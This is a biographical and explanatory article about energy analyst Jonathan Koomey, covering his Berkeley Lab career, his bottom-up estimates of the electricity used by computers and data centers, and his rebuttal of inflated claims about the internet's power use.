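# Jonathan Koomey: his career and his research on the electricity used by computing

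## Education, Berkeley Lab and later posts

Jonathan Koomey is an American energy analyst who has spent much of his career working out how much electricity computers use. He spent almost nineteen years on the staff of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory in Berkeley, California, and now runs a small research firm, Koomey Analytics. People who study AI cite him because AI runs in data centers, the buildings or rooms that house servers and their cooling equipment, and utilities are now making expensive decisions based on forecasts of how much power data centers will need.

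Latitude Media's *A skeptic's take on AI electricity load growth* introduces Koomey as one of the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory researchers who rebutted a 1999 claim that the internet would soon use half of US electricity. Engineers also know him for Koomey's law, a trend in how many computations a machine performs per unit of energy.

### Harvard and the Energy and Resources Group

Koomey earned a bachelor's degree in History and Science at Harvard in 1984, taking courses in subjects ranging from physics and computer science to philosophy. His honors thesis, *Energy Policy in Transition: The Rise of Conservation*, examined energy policy just after the assumed link between energy use and economic growth had failed. Until 1973, US energy use and economic output had grown nearly in step. Many analysts considered this an "ironclad link" and concluded that using less energy would make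 the country poorer. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, however, the economy kept growing while energy use stayed more or less flat. Koomey (2026) still cites the thesis on this point on the blog page *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*, beside a chart that now runs to 2025.

From Harvard he went to the Energy and Resources Group at the University of California, Berkeley, where he studied energy engineering, physics, economics and policy together. He earned a master's degree there in 1986 and a doctorate in 1990. In his dissertation, *Energy Efficiency in New Office Buildings*, he examined why developers kept putting up office buildings that used more energy than made financial sense. LBNL's catalog record wrongly dates the dissertation to 2004, but Koomey's résumé gives 1990, and a 1994 paper already cites it.

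There was disagreement over whether that question had an answer. Koomey (2008), in *Testimony of Jonathan Koomey, Ph.D*, told a committee of Congress a joke about the dispute, in which an engineer sees a $20 bill on the sidewalk and an economist says that this is impossible, because somebody would already have picked it up. By the same reasoning, if efficient equipment really saved money, people would have bought it. Koomey added that his collaborator Florentin Krause thought the bill was better described as 2,000 pennies, meaning that the money is there but is a nuisance to pick up.

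Levine, Hirst and colleagues (1994), in *Energy Efficiency, Market Failures, and Government Policy*, a paper that Koomey co-wrote, restate the dissertation's way of deciding such cases. Suppose that an efficient product pays for itself and is easy to buy, and that most people who could use it don't. There are four possible explanations:

1. The product has hidden costs, such as worse light or a troublesome installation.
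2. The analyst has put wrong numbers into the calculation.
3. The product is too new for buyers to have caught up with it.
4. Something in the market is failing, for instance because buyers lack information or cannot borrow.

Anyone who can rule out the first three is left with the fourth.

Their clearest example is the ballast, the part that regulates the current in a fluorescent lamp. The efficient version differed from the standard one only in its core winding. It cost $15.40 instead of $11.00 and drew 11 watts less, which saves 29 kilowatt-hours over an office year of 2,600 hours. Spread over the ballast's life at a 6% discount rate, the extra $4.40 comes to 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour saved, when commercial customers were paying 7.4 cents. Yet the standard ballast would have had about 90% of the 1987 market if a few states had not banned it. Hidden costs can't explain this, since the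 two ballasts give the same light and the efficient one lasts longer. Novelty can't explain it either, since the efficient ballast had been on sale for years. The only doubtful number in the calculation was operating hours, and the efficient ballast paid off above 600 hours a year, far fewer than any commercial building keeps its lights on.

This argument seems convincing for ballasts, but it is less clear how widely it applies. The paper deliberately concentrates on products where hidden costs are implausible, so it can show that market failures exist but not how much of the waste in a whole office building they account for. An argument by elimination also depends on a complete list of possible costs, and an economist can always suspect one that nobody wrote down. According to the paper, the dispute had to be settled product by product, with data on what people buy and what it costs them,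 which is more or less the work Koomey did in his later career.

### Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 1984 to 2003

According to a résumé Koomey wrote around 2004, he started at LBNL as a research assistant in October 1984, shortly after he left Harvard, and stayed in that job until he finished his doctorate.

He was a graduate student of Arthur Rosenfeld, a particle physicist who had switched to energy after the 1973 oil embargo and who founded the laboratory's Center for Building Science. In an obituary, *In Memoriam* (Koomey Analytics, 2017), Koomey and two other former students wrote that Rosenfeld kept asking questions such as which activities and devices used the country's energy. They also recalled that in 1975 California's utilities wanted permits for 17 gigawatts of new power plants by 1987, but quietly dropped all but 3 gigawatts. They also cited a report from the RAND research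 institute which projected that the state would need 150 gigawatts of new plants by 2000. The state's total peak demand in 2017 was 60 gigawatts. They credited the efficiency policies that Rosenfeld championed for the lower demand, as one would expect from admirers, though other factors surely helped. Koomey trained among people who had seen official demand forecasts turn out far too high, which probably influences how he reads new ones.

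After a year as a postdoc, Koomey started the End-Use Forecasting group in 1991. An end use is a job that energy is used for, such as lighting a room, chilling food or running a computer. He supervised more than a dozen researchers and other staff on a budget of $1.5 million to $2 million a year. The group's main customers were the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Much of its work supported ENERGY STAR, the voluntary label for products that save their owners money and cut pollution, and the group supplied the EPA with technical and market analysis for it. In 1998 Koomey led the team that analyzed the Clinton administration's proposed tax incentives for efficient building equipment.

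The largest projects of these years were two studies of how the United States could cut its carbon emissions. Five Department of Energy laboratories (Argonne, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory) published the first in 1997. The second, *Scenarios for a Clean Energy Future*, followed in 2000. Koomey was a primary author of both. He led the analysis of buildings and was responsible for combining the cost analysis with the modeling.

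The analysts in the second study first estimated what they called the techno-economic potential, which is the savings if everyone chose the cost-effective option each time old equipment wore out. Nobody expects that to happen, so they then assumed particular policies and estimated what fraction of the potential those policies would capture. Koomey told Congress that modest policies would capture a little over a third, or about 10% of the energy that buildings would otherwise have used after 20 years, and that a more aggressive package would capture about half, or 15%. The estimate of the potential is based on engineering data, while the fraction is much closer to a judgment about politics and human behavior. Koomey granted in the same testimony that only trying the policies would give a precise answer.

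He also explained why the studies did not simply rely on a carbon tax. A tax of $50 per metric ton of carbon, enough to change which power plants get built, would have added about 12 cents to the price of a gallon of gasoline, which was then $4. In buildings, the person who buys the equipment often doesn't pay the energy bill, so the buyer may never face a higher energy price.

### How a bottom-up estimate works

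Nearly everything Koomey later did on computers uses a method that was routine in his group, the bottom-up estimate. An analyst counts the devices, finds out how much power each kind draws and for how long, and multiplies:

*electricity per year = number of devices × average watts × hours of use per year*

One million computers that each draw 100 watts for 2,000 hours a year use 200 billion watt-hours, or 0.2 terawatt-hours (TWh). A terawatt-hour is one billion kilowatt-hours. To estimate the use of a whole sector, an analyst repeats this calculation for each type of device and adds up the results.

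The arithmetic is simple, but the three inputs are hard to get. There is usually no count of the devices in use, so the analyst has to estimate it from sales. If manufacturers ship 250,000 computers a year and each lasts four years, a million are in use at any time. If they last five years, 1.25 million are in use, and the estimate rises to 0.25 TWh with no change in the power measurements. In *Miscellaneous Electricity Use in the U.S. Residential Sector*, Sanchez, Koomey and colleagues (1998) used this approach, with shipment data and a consistent accounting of the stock, to estimate household electricity use outside the usual large categories.

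Power is also hard to estimate, because a machine draws different amounts when it is busy, idle and switched off. If the computers in the example draw 5 watts during the other 6,760 hours of the year, they use 0.034 TWh, or 17%, more than the simple calculation shows. Errors in power and hours also multiply, so an analyst who overstates both by 20% ends up 44% too high.

An advantage of the method is that a critic can see where an estimate went wrong. Someone who doubts the 0.2 TWh can measure some computers or look up the sales figures, and replace one number while keeping the rest. A trend line drawn through past totals has no separate inputs to check in this way. But a bottom-up estimate leaves out every device the analyst didn't think of, and it describes the present much better than the future. Estimating a figure for ten years from now still requires guessing how many machines people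 will own and what those machines will be doing. In his 2004 Stanford course on energy forecasting, Koomey taught the method alongside trend-based approaches, econometric projections and scenario analysis.

Koomey first studied computers as one of several kinds of office equipment that use electricity. The 1994 paper on market failures uses personal computers and office equipment as examples, along with ballasts and refrigerators, and in 1996 he assessed the energy use of office equipment for the International Energy Agency in Paris. Congress scheduled him to testify in September 2001 on the electricity used by data centers, but it canceled the hearings after the September 11 attacks and never rescheduled them.

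### Posts after 2003

Koomey's staff job at LBNL ended in June 2003. He seems to have handed over his group a little earlier, since he led it from 1991 to 2002 according to his testimony. In July 2003 he became a senior fellow at Rocky Mountain Institute, an energy research organization, where he took part in a 2004 study of how the United States could stop depending on oil. His university posts since then have been mostly at Stanford, according to Koomey Analytics' *About*. The table adds some details from his résumé, HuffPost's *Jonathan G. Koomey, Ph.D* and buresund.nu's *Jonathan G. Koomey* (2010).

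| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| September 2003 to June 2004 | MAP/Ming visiting professor in energy and environment, Stanford |
| 2004 to August 2012 | Consulting professor, civil and environmental engineering, Stanford |
| Fall 2008 | Shimizu visiting professor, Stanford |
| Fall 2009 | Visiting professor, School of Forestry and Environmental Studies, Yale |
| Fall 2011 | Visiting professor, Energy and Resources Group, UC Berkeley |
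| September 2012 to November 2016 | Research fellow, Steyer-Taylor Center for Energy Policy and Finance, Stanford |
| Spring 2013 | Lecturer in management, Graduate School of Business, Stanford |
| November 2016 to June 2018 | Lecturer in Earth Systems, Stanford |
| Fall 2025 | Visiting professor, UC Berkeley |

Koomey first came to Stanford University as a visiting professor in the 2003-4 academic year. Stanford's *2003-2004 MAP/Ming Visiting Professor* describes the courses he taught in the winter and spring quarters of 2004, and his résumé gives the same year. A biography in Stanford's course catalog dates the visit a year late, to 2004-5.

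Several of Koomey's biographies say he worked at LBNL for "more than two decades". He was on the staff from October 1984 to June 2003, which is eighteen years and nine months. But the Stanford page from 2003-4 describes him as on leave from the laboratory, and when he testified to Congress in July 2008 he gave his position as project scientist at LBNL. Counting that later affiliation takes the total past twenty years, so the phrase is defensible, though it doesn't describe his time on the staff.

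### Koomey Analytics

Koomey Analytics is a research firm whose website lists two people, Koomey and Zachary Schmidt. Schmidt, an analyst, has worked there for more than a decade and builds software and analyzes data. They write peer-reviewed articles and reports for universities, nonprofits and companies, often with outside co-authors.

Computing is only part of what they do. Each year they compile US government figures on energy, electricity and economic output, and they correct them where the official series mislead. Power from rooftop solar panels that a house uses itself, for instance, doesn't show up in electricity sales, so they add it back. In early 2026 they released a software package for people who model future greenhouse gas emissions. It builds on a 2006 Stanford dissertation by Holmes Hummel, on whose committee Koomey sat, and it starts from a formula known as the Kaya identity:

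*CO₂ emissions = population × income per person × energy per dollar of income × CO₂ per unit of energy*

The package splits these factors further and adds emissions from outside the energy sector, so that a modeler can see which assumption makes two scenarios differ. This approach is similar to a bottom-up estimate, in that the individual factors are much easier to check than the total.

The firm also publishes a partial list of its clients. Nine of the fourteen companies listed make chips, computers or consumer electronics, or run large online services. Among them are AMD, Intel, IBM, Microsoft, Samsung and eBay. These companies have an interest in what the public believes about computing's electricity use, but they also have the data, so an analyst who refused to deal with them would know less.

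Koomey Analytics states that clients sometimes ask to keep results private but that they "usually agree to publish some or all of that work". This is a fairly open policy for a consultancy. Outsiders can check the methods and numbers in whatever is published, but they can't tell what stayed private or whether the unpublished results would contradict the published ones.

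## The dispute over the internet's electricity use, and his books

Koomey had been counting office machines for years before many people outside his field noticed his work. On 31 May 1999 *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", by its columnist Peter Huber and Mark Mills, who ran a consulting firm. They wrote that the internet used about 290 TWh a year, or 8% of US electricity, and that all computing used 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that computing would use half of the grid's power within a decade.

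The figures came from a longer report, *The Internet Begins with Coal*, which Mills had written for the Greening Earth Society. The society was an offshoot of the Western Fuels Association, a cooperative that supplies coal to power companies. Mills was the society's science adviser and called it "pro-coal". Amory Lovins, who ran research at Rocky Mountain Institute, complained that *Forbes* readers never learned of the connection. He later reprinted the article, with the emails that followed it, in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999).

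### The memo of December 1999

Skip Laitner, an EPA official, asked Koomey's group to check the numbers. *Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"* (Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues, 1999) covered only current use, not the forecast. Mills had built his estimate from the bottom up, as Koomey's group did, so they could replace his inputs one at a time.

| Item | Mills's assumption | Mills, TWh | LBNL's assumption | LBNL, TWh |
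|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large dot-com companies | 33,000 at 250 kW, with cooling | 72 | 19.2 kW each, with cooling | 5.5 |
| Web servers | 4 million at 1.5 kW | 52 | 0.8 million at 0.3 kW | 2.1 |
| Telephone central offices | 500 kW each | 43 | 3.3 kWh per thousand minutes of calls | 4.8 |
| Office PCs | 40 million; typically 1 kW, 12 hours a week | 44 | Typically 200 W, 7 hours a week | 7.2 |
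| Home PCs | 41 million; typically 1 kW, 12 hours a week | 31 | Typically 200 W, 7 hours a week | 5.0 |
| Routers on the internet | 2 million at 1 kW | 16 | 0.3 kW each | 4.8 |
| Routers in local and company networks | 1 million at 1 kW | 8 | 0.05 kW each | 0.4 |
| Making the equipment | 19.5 million units at 1,500 kWh | 29 | 300 kWh each | 6.0 |
| Total | | 295 | | 36 |

For example, Mills estimated that a typical computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts. At LBNL, a 500 MHz Pentium III without power-saving features averaged about 40 watts over a day, and a typical 17-inch monitor drew about 90. Twenty people shared the office printer, which drew 163 watts while printing, so even constant printing would add only 8 watts per person. These add up to 138 watts, which the group rounded up generously to 200 for its corrected estimate.

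They also reduced the weekly hours of use. Surveys of how long people spent online at home ranged from two to twelve hours a week. Mills had used twelve, and they used the midpoint, seven. With the lower wattage, this cut the estimate for a typical home PC from 624 kWh a year (1,000 watts × 12 hours × 52 weeks) to 73 kWh (200 watts × 7 hours × 52 weeks), a fall of 88%. The whole home category fell by only 84% because they left the hours of heavy users unchanged.

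The largest correction was to mainframes. Mills assumed 250 kilowatts for each mainframe, half for the machine and half for cooling. LBNL's own new supercomputer, which had about 600 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars, drew only slightly more than 125 kilowatts. But Mills counted any computer that cost over $350,000 as a mainframe. The IBM mainframe he cited as the latest technology had a maximum rating of 6.4 kilowatts, and electronic equipment usually draws half its rating or less. Koomey's group took 3.2 kilowatts, quadrupled it to allow for attached equipment, and added 50% for cooling.

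The memo's corrected figure of 0.8 million web servers relies on a guess that each one hosts five websites, and its figure of seven hours a week was a compromise between surveys that disagreed badly. Neither figure changes the result much. With Mills's 4 million servers and twelve hours put back, the total rises from 36 TWh to about 47, and his estimate is still more than six times too high. Most of the gap comes from the wattages, which were the easiest inputs to check.

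### What Mills replied

Mills had already defended his numbers in the emails with Lovins that summer. He said the 1,000 watts included the desktop and a share of the equipment "behind the wall" that an internet-connected PC needs and a stand-alone one doesn't. Lovins asked for an itemized list, since Mills also counted routers and servers separately and might have counted some machines twice. The published exchange contains no such list. When Koomey's group looked at the equipment behind LBNL's own network, they found tens of watts per computer, far less than 800.

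Mills also argued, with some justification, that the comparison should be in kilowatt-hours per year rather than watts. Two LBNL researchers had written to *Forbes*, with co-signers from the EPA and an industry association, that an office PC with its monitor and printer averaged a constant 60 watts. That amounts to 525 kWh a year, and Mills noted that his own assumptions gave about 600. But the 525 kWh covers all uses of the machine and the time it is left on overnight, while Mills meant to count only internet use. In *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, Koomey (2000) estimated that an office PC used about 425 kWh a year in total, and about 140 kWh for the internet if Mills's own one-third share is applied.

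As an outside check, Mills cited a federal survey that, as he read it, showed 43 million office PCs using 98 TWh in 1995. Lovins calculated that this came to 2,279 kWh per PC, which would require every PC to draw 260 watts day and night. He then found that the 98 TWh also covered mainframes, copiers, typewriters and cash registers.

Mills also complained that his critics offered no total of their own. On 18 August he wrote that Lovins's tone had put him off and that discussion could go further only when both sides had presented complete numbers. Lovins answered that a critic only has to show that the foundations are unsound. He was right about the logic, but he had also told Mills that the report would risk a failing grade as an undergraduate paper, which probably made discussion harder. It was still reasonable to want a better number, and nobody had a current one in 1999.

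After the memo appeared, Mills asked Koomey whether he could quote the laboratory as estimating that the internet used 1% of US electricity. Koomey refused, and Mills told Congress that the laboratory had dodged the question. Koomey replied that it was the wrong question, because people use home computers for letters and accounts as well as for the web, so any "internet share" of their electricity is arbitrary. He said a precise figure would also suggest more confidence than Mills's data could support. He also argued that the internet might save electricity elsewhere, such as by reducing the need for office space. These are good reasons not to ask the question, but the memo's own total of 36 TWh was about 1% of US electricity.

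### The full count

Mills testified before a House subcommittee on 2 February 2000, at a hearing about the internet and the Kyoto climate treaty. Koomey's rebuttal that August reprinted the full testimony with his answers inserted between the paragraphs. For example, Mills had cited a survey by the firm Netcraft to defend his figure of 4 million web servers. Koomey quoted Netcraft's description of its method, which counted each hosted domain name as a separate server even when many shared one computer.

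By then his group had finished the count Mills had asked for. It covered all office equipment, whatever people used it for, and came to 71 TWh. Routers and switches added 3 TWh and telephone central offices 12. The total of 86 TWh was 2.6% of US electricity, and manufacturing the equipment added at most another 0.6%. Mills's figure for the same broad category was 13%, about four times as high. Office and network equipment without the telephone system came to about 2%, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Information Technology and Resource Use*. In January 2002 the consulting firm Arthur D. Little put office equipment in commercial buildings at about 3%, in a study that also counted telecommunications equipment.

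In 1995 the group had forecast how much electricity office equipment in commercial buildings would use in 2000, and the new count was within 15% of that forecast. They had underestimated how many people would leave computers and printers on at night.

National statistics supported the same conclusion. Retail electricity sales grew 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 but 2.1% a year afterward, when the internet was spreading fastest. This is weaker evidence than the device counts, because growth in other uses could have slowed at the same time. Koomey acknowledged that proof would require several more years of data.

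He was less careful about Mills's motives. He wrote that Mills's errors were all overestimates, by factors of four to twenty-five, and called them "willful". Anyone can use the table to check the direction of the errors, but it isn't evidence of what Mills intended.

### The PalmPilot and the refrigerator

In 2000 Mills began to claim that a wireless PalmPilot, a handheld organizer, used as much electricity as a refrigerator, including its share of the networks behind it. He put this at 1,000 to 2,000 kWh a year. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory states that Koomey emailed Mills nine times asking for the calculation and never got an answer. The director of an energy research center at Columbia University repeated the claim in a *New York Times* article calling for investment in the grid.

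Mills had published no method, so Koomey, Chong and colleagues (2003) devised one in *Network electricity use associated with wireless personal digital assistants*. They doubled the electricity used by the cellular network, the telephone system and the internet to cover cooling and other auxiliary equipment, then divided it by the data each network carried. This gave about 0.27 kWh per megabyte for the cellular network, 0.14 for the internet and 0.001 for the telephone system. Palm told them that its average wireless user transferred about 100 kilobytes a month, or 1.2 megabytes a year. Each device therefore accounted for about 0.5 kWh of network electricity a year, compared with 900 kWh for a typical refrigerator.

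Even the heaviest 1% of users, at 18 megabytes a year, accounted for only about 7 kWh each. At that rate, a user would have had to move about 2,600 megabytes a year to reach Mills's lower figure. This method divides electricity by data, and other ways of sharing out a network's fixed load would give different answers. But Mills had described his own figure as "pro-rated for each user's share", which sounds like much the same approach.

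### The forecast, and how bad figures spread

The forecast that mattered most to investors was that computing would take half of all electricity. Koomey, Calwell and colleagues (2002) tested it with arithmetic in *Sorry, Wrong Number*. The calculation sets US electricity use in 1999 at 100, with computing at 13 and everything else at 87. Mills expected total demand to grow 3% to 4% a year, and at 3.5% it would reach 146 by 2010. For computing to take half of that, or 73, it would have to grow more than fivefold, by about 17% a year, while all other uses fell from 87 to 73. Under the government's slower growth forecast, other uses would have to fall by a third, even as the number of households rose 12%. Mills had not argued that other uses would decline like this.

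The research institute RAND concluded in 2002 that office and communications equipment would use less than about 5% of US electricity through 2020 in all its scenarios. In 2010 computing used nowhere near half of US electricity. Huber and Mills kept making their claims in print until at least 2003, and Mills later returned to the subject, which led Koomey to post a reading list on the dispute, titled *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die*.

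Meanwhile, researchers at five investment banks relied on the forecast, and a mutual fund advertised in the *Wall Street Journal* that computers would use 50% of US electricity by 2010. Koomey and colleagues found fourteen news stories, editorials and bank reports that repeated the *Forbes* numbers with little or no indication that they were disputed. They had less evidence that the forecast did harm. Koomey knew of one maker of power generators that considered changing its strategy, and he and his co-authors conceded that cause and effect are hard to establish.

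*Sorry, Wrong Number* traced three other energy statistics in the same way, including one on poor power quality, such as voltage dips. In 1989 Jane Clemmensen, a research engineer, roughly estimated what it cost American manufacturers. She guessed that they lost 1.5 to 3 cents per dollar of sales, which on sales of $853.6 billion came to $12.8 to $25.6 billion a year. *Business Week* printed the top of the range and the *Wall Street Journal* the bottom, and neither mentioned that the figure was an illustration or that it covered only manufacturing. Other analysts then used it as the cost of all power failures in the economy, and an industry institute built a $50 billion estimate on it. The number could spread this way without anyone being dishonest, because each person who repeated it only had to leave out a qualification. Clemmensen, by then Jane Thornton, co-authored the paper.

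As a remedy, they propose three steps. The first is to define what the number covers. One megawatt of generating capacity serves about 1,200 California homes on average over the year, but only about 600 at peak hours, so the usual "1,000 homes" can mislead in either direction. The second step is to check the data, including who produced it and whether independent figures agree. The third is to ask whether the conclusion follows.

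*Turning Numbers into Knowledge* (2001; third edition 2017) is Koomey's book-length version of this advice, for students and people who handle figures at work. Its main message is that readers should check published numbers and document their own well enough for others to check. One technique is the back-of-the-envelope calculation, like the one that discredited the 50% forecast. Another is to compare like with like, which Mills failed to do when he told Congress that LBNL's own figure of 50 TWh for 1993 could easily have grown into his 290 TWh. The 50 TWh covered only office equipment in commercial buildings, while the 290 TWh included homes, telephone exchanges and factories.

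An epilogue in the second edition (2008) recounts the dispute with Mills. The dispute is a good argument for the book's methods, but it also shows how much time and money they can take. The quick memo came out more than six months after the *Forbes* article, and the full count took another six months and needed its own funding. Few reporters have that much time, and Koomey, in *Separating Fact From Fiction*, blames shrinking newsrooms for part of the problem.

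### Energy forecasts for the year 2000

Koomey also studied whether anyone could forecast energy use decades ahead. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared old forecasts for the year 2000 with what happened. The United States used about 103 exajoules of primary energy in 2000 (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), at the very bottom of the range that forecasters in the 1970s had thought plausible.

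| Forecast | Predicted for 2000, exajoules | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963, medium case | 141 | 37% too high |
| Last official US forecast before the 1973 oil embargo | 201 | 95% too high |
| Revised forecast by one of its authors, 1975 | 172 | 67% too high |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 | 63% too high |

The economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson assumed oil at about $25 a barrel and electricity at about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, in 2000 dollars, and both assumptions were about right. Their forecast still missed by more than 60%, so wrong prices can't explain the error. Craig and colleagues attribute it to a general failure to foresee how much more efficient the economy could become after the oil shocks. The 1963 forecast was almost exactly right for 1980, but only by luck. Energy use grew faster than predicted in the 1960s and slower in the 1970s, and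 the two errors cancelled.

The same surprise upset all of these forecasts, so their failures are not independent. The record therefore doesn't prove that long-range forecasts always come out too high, and the 1960s show that they can also be too low. It does support the authors' other finding, that forecasters were much too confident.

They argue that people can be highly confident in a model only if the thing it describes keeps the same structure over time. Engineers can predict satellite orbits precisely for this reason, but the structure of an economy changes as people invent things, change their habits and pass laws, sometimes in response to the forecast itself. Making a model more complicated doesn't solve this problem. One study of utility forecasts from 1972 to 1982 found that elaborate statistical models did no better than extending trends and using judgment.

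This is why Koomey prefers scenarios, several worked-out futures with their assumptions stated, to a single prediction. A scenario doesn't have to come true to be useful, because its purpose is to show what follows from a choice. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *EETD energy forecasting*, he adds that every forecast contains hidden assumptions and value judgments, and that the best forecasters make them explicit. This may frustrate a utility deciding whether to build a power plant, since it must still commit to some amount of capacity. Scenarios can at least show which plans would go badly wrong if demand was low.

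In *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling*, Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003) urged forecasters to review their past forecasts, which they rarely did. The U.S. Energy Information Administration does publish such reviews. Its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) compares past projections with outcomes, and describes the projections as what could happen under given assumptions, not what will happen.

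### The climate books

Koomey's books on climate mostly start from a goal and work back to what people would have to do, which doesn't require predicting the future. In *Energy Policy in the Greenhouse* (1989), he, Florentin Krause and the climate scientist Wilfrid Bach began with a limit on global warming and calculated how much carbon the world could still emit. *Cold Cash, Cool Climate* (2012) applies similar reasoning to business and advises entrepreneurs on which products and companies a low-emission economy would need. *Solving Climate Change* (2022), written with Ian Monroe, is a textbook on how to cut emissions to zero.

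## Measuring data centers and the efficiency of computing

The dispute with Mills led to a careful count of the electricity that American office computers used in 2000, but the count was out of date within a few years. Search, music downloads and internet telephony were moving work into data centers, and by 2006 newspapers were reporting that these buildings needed more and more power. The reports were anecdotal, and nobody had a recent total to compare them with. Companies kept the size and power of their data centers secret, and the market researchers who tracked servers guarded their counts.

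### Counting servers

In *Estimating Total Power Consumption by Servers in the U.S. and the World*, Koomey (2007) made a new bottom-up estimate with a grant from the chipmaker AMD and detailed data from the market research firm IDC. IDC sorted servers by price into volume (less than $25,000), mid-range ($25,000 to $500,000), and high-end (more than $500,000). Koomey took the number of servers in each class from IDC, estimated their average power himself, and doubled the total to cover cooling and power losses.

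To estimate the average power of each class of server, he weighted the six most common models by market share. Manufacturers rarely published how much power a server draws in normal operation, so he estimated it from the figures they did publish. If they gave a measured maximum, he took 66% of it for high-end servers and 40% for the others. If he had only the power supply's rating, he took 25% for volume servers, 30% for mid-range and 40% for high-end. He therefore counted a volume server rated at 800 watts as drawing 200 watts; using the rating itself would have overstated its power use fourfold.

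The 2007 estimate left out disk storage and network equipment. Koomey (2008), in *Worldwide electricity used in data centers*, added both, and arrived at these figures for the world in 2005:

| Component | Number in use | Average watts | TWh per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume servers | 25,959,000 | 222 | 50.5 |
| Mid-range servers | 1,264,000 | 607 | 6.7 |
| High-end servers | 59,400 | 8,106 | 4.2 |
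| Storage | | | 7.5 |
| Network equipment inside data centers | | | 7.3 |
| Cooling and power losses | | | 76.2 |
| Total | | | 152.5 |

Data centers used about 1% of the world's electricity in 2005. Their use had slightly more than doubled from 70.8 TWh in 2000, growing 16.7% a year. Most of the increase came from volume servers, the cheapest class of server. Their number rose from 12.2 million to 26 million, while their average power rose only from 183 to 222 watts. In the United States, data centers used 56 TWh in 2005, or 1.5% of the country's electricity.

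Half of the total comes from the multiplier for cooling and power losses. This multiplier, called power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the electricity a whole data center uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. Koomey assumed an average of 2.0, but he knew of only two studies with documented values, and individual sites ranged from 1.2 to over 4. An average of 1.8 would have lowered the total to 137 TWh. Data on the power used by volume servers were also limited, because the six most common models made up only 16% of those in use in 2003. For storage and networks, he had only American ratios, which he applied worldwide. IDC's data may also have missed Google's custom-built servers. A press estimate put Google's fleet at 450,000 machines, which would have added at most 1.7% to the volume class.

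Koomey compared his result for American servers in 2000 with Arthur D. Little's 2002 study and found that his was 16% higher. The results were close partly by luck, because his figure for the power of a volume server was about 50% above the study's and his figure for larger servers was about 30% below, and the two differences offset each other.

Koomey's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than his estimate of the level of electricity use, because he used the same multiplier in both years and the number of volume servers doubled regardless of how much power each one drew.

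### Slower growth after 2005

In the 2008 paper, Koomey also calculated that data centers worldwide would use 268 TWh of electricity in 2010, 76% more than in 2005, if IDC's forecast of server numbers was correct and power per server kept rising as before.

The *New York Times* asked Koomey for an update, which he published as *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010* (2011). IDC had changed its data, so he couldn't repeat the full method and gave a range instead. The lower bound, 203 TWh, assumed that power per server had not risen since 2005. The upper bound, 272 TWh, assumed it had kept rising at the old rate. The midpoint was 238 TWh, 56% more than in 2005. For the United States, the range was 67 to 86 TWh, and the midpoint implied growth of 36%.

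Growth slowed mainly because companies bought fewer servers than expected. IDC had forecast 40.1 million volume servers for 2010, but there were only about 31.6 million. Koomey attributed the difference to the 2008 financial crisis and to virtualization, software that lets one physical server do the work of several. In its 2007 report to Congress, which built on his earlier numbers, the EPA had projected that electricity use by American data centers would nearly double if trends continued, but would be lower with efficiency measures. Actual use was close to the lower projection, but Koomey didn't count this as a success for those measures because it was mostly due to there being fewer machines.

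He also warned that the estimate could be too low. According to anecdotal accounts, 10% to 30% of servers in many data centers were "comatose", meaning they drew power but no longer did anything useful. In some buildings nobody knew these servers were there, so they were probably missing from some of the counts.

### The plateau

In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, an LBNL study that Koomey co-wrote, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2016) estimated that American data centers used 70 TWh in 2014, only 4% more than in 2010. They projected another 4% increase by 2020, to about 73 TWh. Server shipments had grown 15% a year from 2000 to 2005 but only 3% a year after 2010, and nearly all of the later growth was in shipments to very large "hyperscale" data centers. Operators of hyperscale data centers keep their servers busier, so they need fewer for the same work, and they waste less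 electricity on cooling. Power per server had stayed about the same since 2005.

Shehabi and colleagues also estimated how much electricity data centers would have used if the industry had stopped improving their efficiency in 2010. They froze the PUE, how busy servers were, how far servers cut their power when idle, and the power used by disks and network ports, but let chips keep getting faster. American data centers would then have used over 600 TWh more across the decade.

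Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), a paper in *Science* with Koomey among its authors, found much the same for the whole world. Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, gives the main results for 2010 to 2018:

| Measure | Change, 2010 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| Data storage capacity | 26 times as much |
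| Data center internet traffic | 11 times as much |
| Compute instances | 6.5 times as many |
| Physical servers | 30% more |
| Electricity | 6% more (194 to 205 TWh) |

A compute instance is one of several virtual machines running on a physical server. The electricity used per instance fell about 20% a year. Servers became about four times as efficient, each task needed about a fifth as many servers, and the average PUE fell by 25%.

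The paper was partly a reply to researchers who had concluded that data center electricity use had doubled since 2010 and would soon triple or quadruple. Masanet and Lei (2020) explain in *How much energy do data centers really use?* that such forecasts went wrong because researchers scaled up an old bottom-up estimate using growth in internet traffic or data center spending. Those indicators capture growth in demand but very little of the improvement in efficiency.

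Masanet and Lei also used the new total, 205 TWh, to test a popular claim that data centers emit as much carbon dioxide as all the world's aircraft, or about 900 billion kilograms a year. For the claim to be true, data centers would have to emit 4.4 kilograms for each kilowatt-hour they use, while an average coal plant emits about one kilogram per kilowatt-hour.

The later studies also corrected Koomey's own earlier work. The 2020 figure of 194 TWh for 2010 is below the lower bound he gave in 2011, and his midpoint was 22% above the newer figure. The 2016 study implies that American data centers used about 67 TWh in 2010, at the bottom of his range. Because careful estimates for the same year can differ by a fifth, nobody could detect growth of 6% by comparing estimates from different studies. The 6% figure is credible because the 2020 study used one method for both years.

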